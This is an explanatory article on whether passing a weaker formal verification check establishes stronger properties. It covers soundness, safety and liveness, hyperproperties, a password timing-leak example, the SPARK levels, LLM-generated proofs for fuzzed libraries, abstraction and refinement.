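# Whether Passing a Weaker Formal Verification Check Establishes Stronger Properties

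## What a verifier's pass asserts, and what "weaker" can mean

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a precisely written requirement. A test runs the system on one input, while a proof covers every input and every course of events that the mathematical description of the system allows, even when there are infinitely many. Engineers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library in this way, and over the past decade researchers have built tools that do something similar for neural networks.

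A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs, and a pass is its report of success. Verifiers differ greatly in what they can prove and how much of a system they cover, so people with a pass from a less demanding check often want to know whether it also establishes a stronger property. That depends on what the pass asserts and in what sense the check was weak.

### The three parts of a pass

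A verifier's pass asserts that a model M satisfies a property P under assumptions A. M is a mathematical description of the system, which may be the program text with a fixed meaning for each instruction, a simpler machine extracted from that text, or a neural network treated as a function on numbers. The assumptions A limit which inputs the system may receive and how its environment may behave. P is the requirement, and its written form is the specification.

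For example, a function adds one to a whole number x, and P is the property that the result is greater than x. If M uses unbounded integers, P holds for every x. If M uses 32-bit signed integers, P fails when x is 2,147,483,647, the largest such integer, because adding one overflows. P holds again if we also assume that x is below a million. "The function is verified" could describe either the pass with unbounded integers or the pass that assumes x is below a million.

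For neural networks, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the same statement as

x ∈ X ⟹ f(x) ∈ Y

where f is the network, X the set of inputs under consideration and Y the set of acceptable outputs. To verify local robustness around one image x₀, X contains every input within a distance ε of x₀, and Y contains every output in which the correct label scores highest. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, cast the attacker who perturbs the image as the environment, which is another way of filling in A.

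Different people often supply the three parts. Whoever writes the specification chooses P, a task that the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) counts among the field's hardest and least discussed problems. For instance, much of the literature defines robustness by a numerical distance between images, but a slightly rotated image can fall outside any such distance. The same problem occurs in ordinary software. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose code carried out each request exactly once, although its specification never required that, so the proof would not have ruled out a version that did otherwise.

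A tool may produce M. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a pipeline in which a language model writes a robot controller in Java, software extracts a state machine and other formal descriptions from the Java, and three verifiers check those descriptions. The paper concedes that a reproducible extraction does not show that the extracted model means the same as the Java. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes the same objection to proofs about a "world model" of an AI system's surroundings. He argues that such a proof moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches the world. He is right about that much, because a proof takes its M as given.

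### The tools and what they return

A type checker examines a program's text to test whether each operation receives the kind of value it can handle, such as numbers for addition. It either accepts the program or reports where a mismatch occurs. Acceptance means only that the program will not hit a type error when it runs.

A static analyser also examines a program's text without running it. It computes facts that hold on every run, such as "x always lies between 1 and 5", and returns those facts, or a warning wherever it could not exclude an error. Many warnings are false, and Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* gives "false alarms kill an analyzer" as the field's golden rule. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes one of the compromises designers make in response, called "soundiness", in which the analysis is reliable except on program features it cannot yet handle.

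A model checker checks every state that a model, usually one with finitely many states, can reach. It returns either a pass or a trace, a sequence of steps ending in a violation. FDR4, one of the three verifiers in FORGE, does this for deadlock, a state in which the system can take no further step.

A deductive verifier takes a program and its contracts, which state what each function may assume, what it must guarantee, and what stays true through every iteration of a loop (the loop invariant). The verifier translates the program and contracts into logical formulas, sends them to an automatic solver, and lists the formulas the solver proved. Dafny, a Microsoft Research language with a built-in verifier, works this way. People have to supply the contracts, and *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) reports that non-experts find loop invariants difficult to write.

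With a proof assistant such as Isabelle, a person states a theorem and guides the proof. The software automates some of the steps, checks all of them, and returns either an accepted theorem or the goals that remain unproved.

A neural network verifier takes a network, a specification and usually a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition with standard file formats for networks and specifications. In the competition, the specification describes a violation, so a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. The result is "holds", "violated" with an offending input, or no answer, because the tool either returned "unknown" or ran out of time.

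### Soundness and completeness

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, reduce a verifier V to its logic: a procedure that takes a program and a property, always finishes, and answers "true" or "don't know". With M for the program and P for the property, their two definitions come to this:

- V is sound if V(M, P) = true implies that M satisfies P.
- V is complete if M satisfies P implies that V(M, P) = true.

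Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that always answers "don't know" is sound. In general, a verifier cannot be both sound and complete. Cousot and his co-authors prove a version of Rice's theorem, a classical result about what computers can decide: for properties of what a program computes, a sound and complete verifier exists only if every property it handles is trivial, meaning true of all programs or of none. So a sound verifier for general programs must leave some true properties unproved. For example, type checkers for the usual type systems reject the function `fun x → x x`, which applies its argument to itself, even though it is harmless as it stands.

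The theorem does not cover some narrower classes of system. A neural network without loops, for example, performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as complete if it ends with a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Such verifiers exist for common network designs, though they can take far too long to finish.

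The meaning of "sound" depends on what a tool's results claim. Yannis Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, defines it in his lecture slides as "analysis claim implies truth". If a bug finder's claim is "this program has a race", soundness means that each reported race is real. A sound bug finder can still miss races, so a clean report does not show that a program is free of them and does not count as a pass.

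### Four ways for a check to be weaker

Sometimes the weaker check proves a less demanding property. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares definitions of robustness that the literature tends to conflate. Standard robustness requires that the output move by at most δ whenever the input moves by at most ε. Lipschitz robustness requires that the output move by at most L times the distance that the input moved. With the paper's settings (ε = 0.1, δ = 10, L = 10), Lipschitz robustness keeps every output change within 1, so standard robustness follows. Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness, because an input change of 0.01 that shifts the output by 5 stays within the standard limit of 10 but exceeds the Lipschitz limit of 0.1 for that distance.

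In Casadio and colleagues' experiment, two such checks gave very different results. For a network trained for Lipschitz robustness on clothing images, the verifier Marabou proved standard robustness around all 200 test images and Lipschitz robustness around none. Casadio and colleagues also conclude that verifying Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible for solvers like Marabou, so some of the missing proofs may reflect the solver's limits rather than the network's behaviour.

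A check can also be weaker because it covers fewer behaviours or uses a simplified model. If a tool follows a loop for ten iterations and finds no error, the eleventh could still contain one. If a proof treats a network's arithmetic as exact, the network may behave differently on a real chip, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents networks built to exploit that difference. In each example, the weaker and stronger checks share the same property P but differ in M or A, and summaries of results seldom mention either.

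Two checks can also prove different properties under the same name. One of the FORGE controllers had a final mode with no instructions. FDR4 passed the controller as free of deadlock, but Isabelle could not complete its proof of "deadlock freedom" because that proof required each mode to be covered by some operation, and the final mode was not. FDR4's property concerned how the running machine behaves, while Isabelle's concerned how its description is built. Wei and colleagues call the empty mode benign at the level of the Java code, so neither tool had made a mistake.

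The same problem arises with "robustness". Suppose a network gives an image a 51% chance of being a 7, and a small perturbation lowers this to 49%, so that the answer changes to 9. Classification robustness, which requires the label to stay the same, fails, but standard robustness, which limits how much the output can change, holds because the shift is so small. If the perturbation instead raises the 51% to 91%, the label stays the same, but standard robustness may fail. Neither property implies the other, so neither check is stronger.

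Finally, a check may be weaker only in that it ends without an answer more often for the same M, A and P. For example, a toy network might take an input x between 0 and 1, copy it in each of two neurons, and subtract one copy from the other in the output neuron, so the true output is always 0. Interval arithmetic, which takes little computation, tracks a separate range for each neuron and ignores that the two copies are always equal. It therefore computes an output range of −1 to 1, which proves that the output is below 2 but not that it is below 0.6. Branch and bound, which takes more computation, splits the input range in half and repeats the calculation for x between 0 and 0.5 and for x between 0.5 and 1. Both times the computed output range is −0.5 to 0.5, which proves that the output is below 0.6.

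Branch and bound added nothing to the pass for "below 2". Interval arithmetic is sound, so its pass already means that the property holds of the model. A second sound tool, however powerful, can only return the same pass or no answer, because no counterexample exists. At most, running it guards against a bug in the first tool.

Interval arithmetic also simplifies, but it differs from the checks on simplified models in the direction of its error. As *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains for approximate verifiers generally, the computed set of outputs contains every real output and perhaps some extra ones, so if the whole set meets the specification, the real outputs do too. A check that stops after ten rounds of a loop leaves out real behaviours, so its pass doesn't show that those behaviours meet the specification.

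### A failed proof and a counterexample

If a system passes the quick check but a stronger tool then fails to prove a harder property, the failure does not show that the property is false. On the toy network, interval arithmetic failed to prove "below 0.6" although the output is always 0. Some reports also describe this outcome misleadingly. Liu and colleagues note that a solver may return "violated" when its over-approximated outputs extend beyond the permitted set, even though the real outputs all stay inside.

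*Your Proof Fails?* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes three reasons a proof can fail in a deductive verifier. The code may break its specification, the prover may lack the ability or time to find a proof, or a helper function's contract may guarantee too little. The third is the least obvious, and one of the paper's small C programs illustrates it. Three helpers each add 2 to a variable, and the main function, which calls all three, must add at least 4. It adds 6, so the property is true. However, each helper's contract guarantees only that it adds at least 1. The verifier uses the contracts, not the helpers' code, so it can conclude only that the total is at least 3, and the proof fails. The solver may produce a supposed counterexample in which each helper adds 1, which the actual code never does.

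To tell the causes apart, they generated tests. They took 20 correct C programs and made 928 altered copies with one deliberate change in each. The verifier proved 80 of the copies, which left 848 failed proofs. For 824 of these, testing found a concrete input that explained the failure. In at least 776 cases the code conflicted with the specification, and many of the rest were caused by a weak contract. Testing found no explanation for the other 24. The high share of conflicts is weak evidence about failed proofs in everyday work, because the experimenters planted the faults themselves. The 24 unexplained failures are more instructive, because even after testing nobody could say whether those programs were wrong.

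A counterexample removes that uncertainty because anyone can run the system on the input and see the property fail, without trusting the tool that found it. The neural network competition relies on this when two verifiers disagree. The one that reported a violation must produce an input, and the organisers run the network on it. Verifiers earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

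Even so, the counterexample has to violate the same P. Earlier editions accepted inputs that met the description of a violation only within a small numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another refuted a slightly different one. In 2026 the input had to fit the description exactly. If the network's output missed the description by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result no longer counted against a rival's proof.

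### The short answer

A pass establishes that M under A satisfies P, along with anything that logically follows. For example, a proof of Lipschitz robustness is also a proof of standard robustness, which is less demanding. If a check is sound and is weaker only because it more often ends without an answer, its pass establishes as much as a stronger check's pass would. If the check is weaker in another way, its pass does not establish the stronger property without a further argument, such as a theorem that derives the stronger property from the weaker one or a proof that the simplified model left no behaviour out.

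## Classes of property, and why a lower one does not imply a higher one

Whether a stronger property follows from a weaker one depends largely on what kind of property each is. Computer scientists classify properties by the evidence needed to show a violation. For some properties, a finite part of one run is enough. Others require a whole run, which may be infinite, or a comparison of several runs. Proving a property of one kind usually does not establish properties of the other kinds.

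### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport distinguished safety from liveness in 1977, while working on proofs about programs with several processes. A safety property requires that something bad, such as a division by zero, never happens. A liveness property requires that something good, such as an answer to every request, eventually happens.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave liveness a formal definition in 1985. They treat one run of a system as a trace, an infinite sequence of states, in which a run that stops repeats its final state forever. A property P is then a set of traces, and a system satisfies P if every trace it can produce belongs to P. In these terms:

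- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that belongs to P.

Once a program has divided by zero, nothing it does can undo the violation. But a client who has waited an hour for an answer may still get one in the next second, so no finite observation can show that "every request eventually gets an answer" is false.

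Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let the safety property S contain every trace whose finite prefixes can each be extended to a trace in P, and let the liveness property L contain every trace that is in P or outside S. The traces in both S and L are then exactly the traces in P.

S is a safety property because a trace falls outside it only when some finite beginning of the trace can't be extended to a trace in P, and then no continuation of that beginning is in S. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended to a trace in L. If the beginning can be extended to a trace in P, that trace is also in L. If it can't, every continuation lies outside S and is therefore in L.

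Suppose P is "the program halts with the right answer". The construction makes S "the program never halts with a wrong answer" and L "the program halts". Verification researchers call S partial correctness and L termination, and they often prove the two separately.

Partial correctness alone can be of little use. In *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*, Li, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe a sorting function whose contract requires the output to be an ordered rearrangement of the input. A function that generates random sequences until one is an ordered rearrangement meets that contract whenever it returns, but it might run forever. They warn that a prover may show that code meets its contract without showing that it terminates.

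An even simpler system is a lift that never moves and keeps its doors closed. It never travels with its doors open and never overshoots a floor. It meets every requirement of the form "never do X", where X is some action, but it fails the requirement to take passengers to their floors.

zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a costlier failure of this kind. It concerns a design for the Ethereum blockchain in which every block of transactions must come with a cryptographic proof that its execution was correct. A program known as a zkVM produces these proofs. If a valid block happens to use an instruction that crashes the zkVM, no honest participant can produce the proof, and the network cannot finalise the block. The safety property "the network never accepts an invalid block" still holds while the network stalls. An attacker could cause the stall deliberately with a crafted transaction.

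Some safety properties do imply a liveness property. "Every request gets an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, because ten seconds without an answer violate it, and it implies that every request eventually gets an answer. The motionless lift would fail a requirement with a deadline. But deadlines are hard to prove. Li and colleagues at the defence company BAE Systems knew of modelling tools that estimate how long a function takes, but none that formally guarantee a time limit.

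### Properties that compare several runs

A safety or liveness property holds or fails for each run separately. In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider studied requirements that cannot be evaluated one run at a time. A hyperproperty is a set of systems, each represented by the set of all runs it can produce. The standard example is the absence of information leaks, which requires that an outside observer see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in a secret.

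A device with one secret bit and one visible output bit shows why no trace property can express the absence of leaks. In run a, the secret and the output are both 0, and in run b, they are both 1. A device that can produce only run a leaks nothing, since its output never varies, and the same is true of a device that can produce only run b. Any trace property that holds for both of these devices also holds for a device that can produce both runs, but that device's output reveals its secret.

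Suppose some trace property P held for exactly those devices that leak nothing. Runs a and b would both belong to P. But the device that displays its secret produces only those two runs, so it would also satisfy P, which contradicts the supposition. A verifier that examines runs one at a time therefore cannot establish the absence of leaks unless someone first reformulates the problem, for instance by treating two copies of the program as one.

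A program can therefore be entirely correct and still leak. For example, a program that adds two numbers might always return the right sum but pause for a second first if a secret bit is 1, which reveals the bit to anyone timing it. A program that doesn't leak can also be incorrect. If an addition program prints 0 whatever its input, it leaks nothing, but it does not add its inputs.

### A password comparison at every level

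Suppose a program stores a four-byte password and compares a guess with it like this:

```
for i = 0 to 3:
    if guess[i] ≠ stored[i]: return false
return true
```

The function passes a type checker because it compares bytes with bytes and returns a truth value. A static analyser can establish that `i` stays between 0 and 3, so the function never reads outside either array. The loop runs at most four times, so the function terminates. A deductive verifier can prove functional correctness, which here means that the function returns "true" exactly when all four bytes match.

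The running time, however, depends on where the first wrong byte is. The function makes one comparison if the first byte of a guess is wrong, and two if only the first byte is right. An attacker who can time the function tries all 256 values of the first byte and keeps the one that takes longest, then does the same for the next byte. The attacker doesn't need timing for the last byte, because the function returns "true" when it is right.

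Guessing a 4-byte password may take up to 256⁴ = 4,294,967,296 attempts without the timing, but 4 × 256 = 1,024 are enough with it. For a 16-byte password, the figures are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ and 4,096. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker may have to repeat each guess many times, but even with a million repetitions per guess, the 16-byte attack would take only about four billion attempts.

This function violates the requirement that any two runs with the same guess and the same answer take the same time, whatever the stored password. The requirement covers only runs with the same answer because the answer has to depend on the stored password. The guess "AAAA" gets the answer "false" against both "BBBB" and "ABBB", but the function compares one character in the first case and two in the second. Neither run is wrong by itself, since there is no correct duration for a single run.

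Programmers usually fix the leak by comparing all four bytes every time, recording any difference and returning the answer at the end. The repaired function meets the same contract as the original, so a verifier for functional correctness passes both and does not detect the leak in the original. The table below compares them with two useless versions, assuming for simplicity that every step takes a fixed time.

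| Property | Stops at first wrong byte | Compares all four bytes | Always returns "false" | Loops forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-correct | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stays in bounds | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Terminates | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Never accepts a wrong guess | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Returns the right answer to every guess | yes | yes | no | no |
| Timing reveals nothing more than the answer | no | yes | yes | yes |

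The version that always returns "false" fails functional correctness because it rejects the right password, but it passes everything else, including the timing requirement that the correct early-exit version fails. All four versions, including the one that never returns a result, meet the requirement "never accepts a wrong guess", even though that sounds like the most important requirement for a password check.

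The classes therefore do not form a single order from weaker to stronger. Functional correctness implies some of the properties above it in the table, since a function that returns the right answer to every guess must also terminate and reject wrong guesses. It does not imply the timing requirement.

### The SPARK levels

Some industrial schemes do arrange properties in levels that a project can work up through. One such scheme is for SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed to be analysed by a tool called GNATprove. AdaCore, which develops the tool, and the defence and electronics company Thales set out five levels of assurance in their *Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK*.

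| Level | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset, which restricts features that make analysis unreliable | Reads of variables that have no value yet, and all run-time errors |
| Bronze | No variable is read before it has a value, data flows as declared, and no two names for the same memory interfere | Overflow, division by zero and array indexes out of range |
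| Silver | No run-time errors of those kinds | Wrong answers, and running out of memory |
| Gold | Selected key properties, such as a limit that a value must never exceed | Any behaviour that the selected properties do not mention |
| Platinum | The full functional requirements, as the contracts state them | Mistakes in the contracts, and leaks through timing |

Each level includes the ones below it, so a Gold result is also a Silver result. The guidance recommends Bronze for as much of the code as possible and Silver as the default target for critical software. It reserves Gold for code with particular safety or security properties to protect, and Platinum for the parts with the highest integrity requirements. The effort rises steeply, since Bronze requires few annotations while Platinum requires a complete formal account of what the code should do.

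The early-exit password function could reach Platinum and still leak. The version that always returns "false" reaches Silver easily, and could reach Gold if the project chose "never accepts a wrong guess" as its key property, in which case only Platinum would expose the fault. Readers therefore learn very little from a Gold label unless the project also names the property it selected.

Termination has no level of its own. Current versions of GNATprove require ordinary functions to terminate, but they check procedures for termination only if the programmer asks. Leaving this choice to the programmer makes sense because a control program meant to run indefinitely would fail a general requirement to terminate. As a result, a reader cannot tell from the level alone whether every part of the program terminates.

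### Powerful checkers and modest properties

The power of a tool and the strength of the property it proves are independent. For example, Li and colleagues used Frama-Clang, a deductive verifier for C++, on a five-line function that adds the numbers from 0 to 9. The proof took seven lines of annotation, and its contract required only that the result be greater than 0. The correct sum is 45, but a function that returned 1 would have met the same contract. Frama-Clang can express the stronger requirement, but someone would have had to add it to the contract.

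In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, published a far larger example, in which they used Anthropic's language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that formal verification was impractical for most software because it took years of expert effort, and that language models have changed this.

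The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the generated input to the library. According to RBC-Ukraine, Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and then wrote proofs for 239 entry points.

The proofs concern compiled machine code for RISC-V processors. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, checked them against the specifications, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning or read the proofs line by line. Reading them would hardly have been possible, because *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts their length at 180 million lines and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion.

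Keles sees two advantages in proving things about compiled code. The proof does not depend on the compiler, and compilers are known to contain many bugs. The same model of the processor also works for every programming language. He adds that people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version, so the pass does not cover copies of the library without the fix. RBC-Ukraine lists several of the bugs. In one, a counter dropped below zero and could cause a write outside the permitted memory during decompression. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which helps explain why years of fuzzing had missed it.

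The proofs address a modest property, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes as whether a program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer put in the code). They cover inputs under 64 MB on a modelled RISC-V machine running a modelled Linux. RBC-Ukraine adds that the programs are single-threaded and statically linked, meaning that each contains all its library code. Most servers and phones use other processors, and the theorem does not directly apply to programs built for those processors because their machine code is different.

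"Would exit normally" also has two readings. It may mean that no run crashes, which is a safety property that an endless loop satisfies, or that every run reaches a normal exit, which includes termination. The difference matters for a library that handles untrusted files, because an input that makes a server hang can disable it as effectively as a crash.

On either reading, a decompression library that ignored its input and exited at once would pass if the fuzz test contained no assertion about the output. An assertion makes the property stronger. For example, if a fuzz test compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, a proof that the assertion never fails also establishes that the round trip preserves the data. Two of the 239 proofs can therefore both count as proofs of crash-freedom but differ a good deal in how much they establish about a library's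 output.

Rocq itself imposes no such limit. Researchers also used it to verify CompCert, a C compiler, by proving the much more demanding theorem that the machine code CompCert produces behaves as the source program prescribes. Less powerful tools can prove some of what the library proofs establish. The Rust compiler excludes memory-safety errors from code in the language's "safe" subset, largely through type checking, without requiring programmers to write proofs. Such code can still stop with an error at run time, so the type check does not establish crash-freedom.

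Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point about Lean, another proof assistant. An Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise the company's software kit for building AI agents, mostly in Lean, and obtained 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not yet settle whether the code is correct, and that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the library proofs support it. The fuzz tests for those libraries already supplied a property that nearly any program should have, so Claude did not have to decide from scratch what each library should do.

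A later Anthropic study, *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), concerns logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow but seldom fails in a way that automated tools notice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the researchers collected 21 such bugs from the database SQLite, the image library image-png and the compression tools zstd and Brotli. Claude received the unpatched source code and had to submit an input that revealed the bug. The input counted as a success if the patched version produced a different result from it. A proof that the unpatched program never crashes would not have ruled out a wrong result of this kind.

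With only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by writing informal correctness proofs. Fuzzing with the model's help found none. When the researchers also gave it the rule each program was supposed to follow, informal proofs found all 21 bugs, code review found 20, and fuzzing found one. Without the rule, the model could follow what the code did but often missed that it was wrong. The sample is small, and several of the models in the study could recall older bugs without seeing any code. But recall should have helped most when the model had only the source code, so it can't easily explain why the rule made such a difference.

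The researchers also applied the code-review method to current software. They found a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's firmware before the chip runs it. The flaw could let unverified firmware run, and a chip can run the wrong firmware without crashing.

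## When a weaker check does establish a stronger property

A proof about a simplified model sometimes also holds for the real system, and a tool that examines one run at a time can sometimes determine whether a program leaks a secret. Each such inference relies on a theorem, and anyone making it has to check that the theorem's premises hold, because the verifier's pass does not establish them.

### Models that include every real behaviour

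A large circuit has too many states for a model checker to examine directly, so engineers often check a smaller model in which one abstract state represents many real ones. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, proved when a result about the small model carries back to the real system. A function h assigns an abstract state to each real state, and the model must meet two conditions:

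- If the real system can start in state s, the model can start in h(s).
- If the real system can step from s to t, the model can step from h(s) to h(t).

Every run of the real system then corresponds to a run of the model, although the model may have extra runs. Any property that holds on all runs of the model, whether safety or liveness, therefore holds on all runs of the system. Researchers call such a model an over-approximation. Interval arithmetic on the toy neural network was a simple example. The general theory of running a program on sets of values is called abstract interpretation.

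One of the paper's examples is a hardware multiplier for 16-bit numbers, which was too complex to check directly. Clarke and his co-authors kept one factor in full but replaced the other factor and the result with their remainders after division by m. They ran the check for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, and the result had the right remainder each time. No two of these divisors share a factor, and their product, 110,880, is larger than the largest 16-bit number, 65,535, so by the Chinese remainder theorem the five remainders determine the result exactly whenever the true product fits into 16 bits. The verification took less than 30 minutes on a workstation of the time.

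The paper points out that the specification accepted any result that came with an overflow signal, so a multiplier that always signalled overflow would have passed. A second check closed most of this gap by replacing each number with its length in binary digits. If the lengths of the two factors add up to 16 or less, the product fits, and if they add up to 18 or more, it overflows. If they add up to 17, the lengths don't determine whether the product fits. For example, 255 (8 binary digits) times 256 (9 binary digits) is 65,280, which fits. A multiplier that wrongly signalled overflow only for this product would pass both checks.

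The theorem does not apply if the model leaves out something the real system can do. The earlier model of x + 1 with unbounded integers is simpler than the 32-bit program, but it omits overflow, so passing the check on the model does not establish the property for the program. Clarke and his co-authors avoided this problem by having a compiler derive the model from the program text, and they proved that the derived model includes every step the program can take. If a person writes the model by hand, someone has to show separately that nothing is missing.

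The theorem also covers only properties of all runs, and some requirements are that a certain run exists. *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022), a set of lecture slides, gives the example that a reset must be reachable from every state the system can reach. Suppose a machine can either overheat, then cool down and reset, or burn out and never work again. A model that merges "overheated" and "burnt out" into one state, "fault", must include a step from "fault" to "reset", because an overheated machine can reset. The model then passes the requirement that a reset is always possible, but the machine violates it because it cannot reset once it has burnt out.

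For such requirements, the model may omit some of the real system's runs but must contain only runs that the system can produce. Clarke and colleagues note that proving the absence of deadlock on an abstract model requires proving a stronger property, that the system does make progress. One of the three writes in a footnote of preferring "systems that will do something useful to those that might".

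### Refinement and the secret bit

Engineers also work in the opposite order: they write an abstract description of what a system may do, prove properties of it, and then build a more detailed system. The detailed system refines the abstract one if the abstract one allows all of its externally visible behaviours. Any trace property that holds for all the abstract system's behaviours then holds for the detailed system's behaviours too, since they are a subset.

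Comparing infinite sets of infinite runs directly is impractical. Abadi and Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, describe a way to do most of the work one step at a time. The prover looks for a function f from the detailed system's states to the abstract system's states that satisfies four conditions:

- f leaves the externally visible part of each state unchanged.
- f takes starting states to starting states.
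- If the detailed system can step from s to t, then the abstract system can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) and f(t) are the same state.
- f turns every complete run of the detailed system into a run that meets the abstract system's remaining requirements, which normally concern liveness.

If such an f exists, the detailed system refines the abstract one. For a queue stored in an array, f would map the array's contents to the sequence of items waiting in the queue.

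The fourth condition is the hardest to check because it concerns whole runs. Leaving it out would be a serious mistake, because the lift that never moves satisfies the other three with respect to the specification of a working lift. Its only state corresponds to the working lift's starting state, and it never takes a step that the specification forbids.

Refinement in this sense also ignores how many steps a system takes. Abadi and Lamport treat two runs as equivalent if they differ only in how many times a state repeats in a row, so that a detailed system may take several internal steps for one abstract step. This is convenient for most purposes, but it discards the information that the password attacker used. Unless the visible state includes a clock, a refinement proof does not establish anything about response times.

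The detailed system may still be a correct refinement even if nobody can find a suitable f. Abadi and Lamport give the example of two clocks that display hours and minutes but hide the seconds. The abstract clock advances by one second per step and the detailed clock by ten. Their displays behave identically, but no f exists, because the abstract clock must take 59 hidden steps between changes of the display and the detailed clock takes only five. Adding a variable that slows the detailed clock without changing its display makes a suitable f possible.

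Abadi and Lamport proved that adding variables of this kind, which record the past or predict the future, always makes a suitable f possible if the two descriptions meet three technical conditions. One condition is that any finite stretch of visible behaviour is compatible with only finitely many hidden states of the abstract system. In his notes on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Lamport recalls that his hunch about the theorem was right, except that the theorem needed hypotheses he had not suspected.

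Refinement can break confidentiality even when it preserves every trace property. Suppose a system holds a secret bit and may output either 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. An observer who sees a 0 learns nothing about the secret, since a 0 was possible either way. This system can be refined into one that always outputs 0 or one that always outputs the secret, and only the second reveals the secret.

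| Secret | Output | May output any bit | Always outputs 0 | Always outputs the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | possible | possible | possible |
| 0 | 1 | possible | impossible | impossible |
| 1 | 0 | possible | possible | impossible |
| 1 | 1 | possible | impossible | possible |

Both versions are refinements, because neither does anything the original system could not do. But anyone who sees the output of the last version learns the secret. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. The designer probably imagined that the system would choose its output at random, but the specification allowed any way of choosing between the two outputs, including copying the secret.

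The loss happens because this form of confidentiality requires certain runs to exist. For every run with one secret, there must be a run with the other secret and the same output. Refinement removes runs, and it can remove the ones that prevented an observer from inferring the secret. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* explains more generally that a hyperproperty of a set of runs does not always hold for a subset, so a secure system can have an insecure refinement.

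Refinement does preserve a stricter form of confidentiality, which requires any two runs with the same public input to produce the same output, whatever their secrets are. Refinement only removes runs, and removing runs cannot create a pair that breaks this rule. The system that may output any bit already breaks it, so a designer who adopted the rule would have to say where the output comes from before building anything. For requirements that do need certain runs to exist, *Mapping Synthesis for Hyperproperties* proposes searching for refinements that preserve them, so the hyperproperty becomes an explicit part of what the tool checks.

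### Turning liveness into safety

Many industrial tools check only safety properties. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) shows how to use such a tool, unchanged, to check liveness. The method works because a system with finitely many states must eventually repeat one. If some run violates the requirement that p eventually happens, then some violating run enters a loop and repeats it forever, with p false throughout.

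The method adds memory to the system. The system saves a copy of its current state at any moment the verifier chooses, and never overwrites it. A separate flag records whether p has happened yet. The new safety property is that whenever the system returns to the saved state, the flag is on. Biere, Artho and Schuppan proved that the extended system satisfies this safety property exactly when the original system satisfies the liveness property.

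Their introductory example is a counter that runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. The variable could also hold −1, but the counter never reaches that value. Suppose someone claims that the counter eventually reaches −1. The checker can save the starting state 0. Four steps later the counter is at 0 again and the flag is still off, which violates the safety property. This run of five states is enough to refute the claim, even though the claim is about infinite runs.

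The paper also describes a cruder method, which counts steps and checks whether p has happened by the time the count equals the number of states. That depth is a completeness threshold, meaning it is always sufficient, but in most systems it is much deeper than the checker needs to search.

Saving a state enlarges the system from n states to 2n(n + 1), so a million states become about two trillion. This increase matters much less for tools that represent sets of states compactly. In an experiment on the protocol that FireWire devices use to elect a leader, checking the largest correct configuration took 357 seconds with the ordinary liveness algorithm and 1,376 seconds with the translation. The translation also took longer overall on a faulty version, although it computed a counterexample in only 19 iterations, compared with 215 for the ordinary algorithm.

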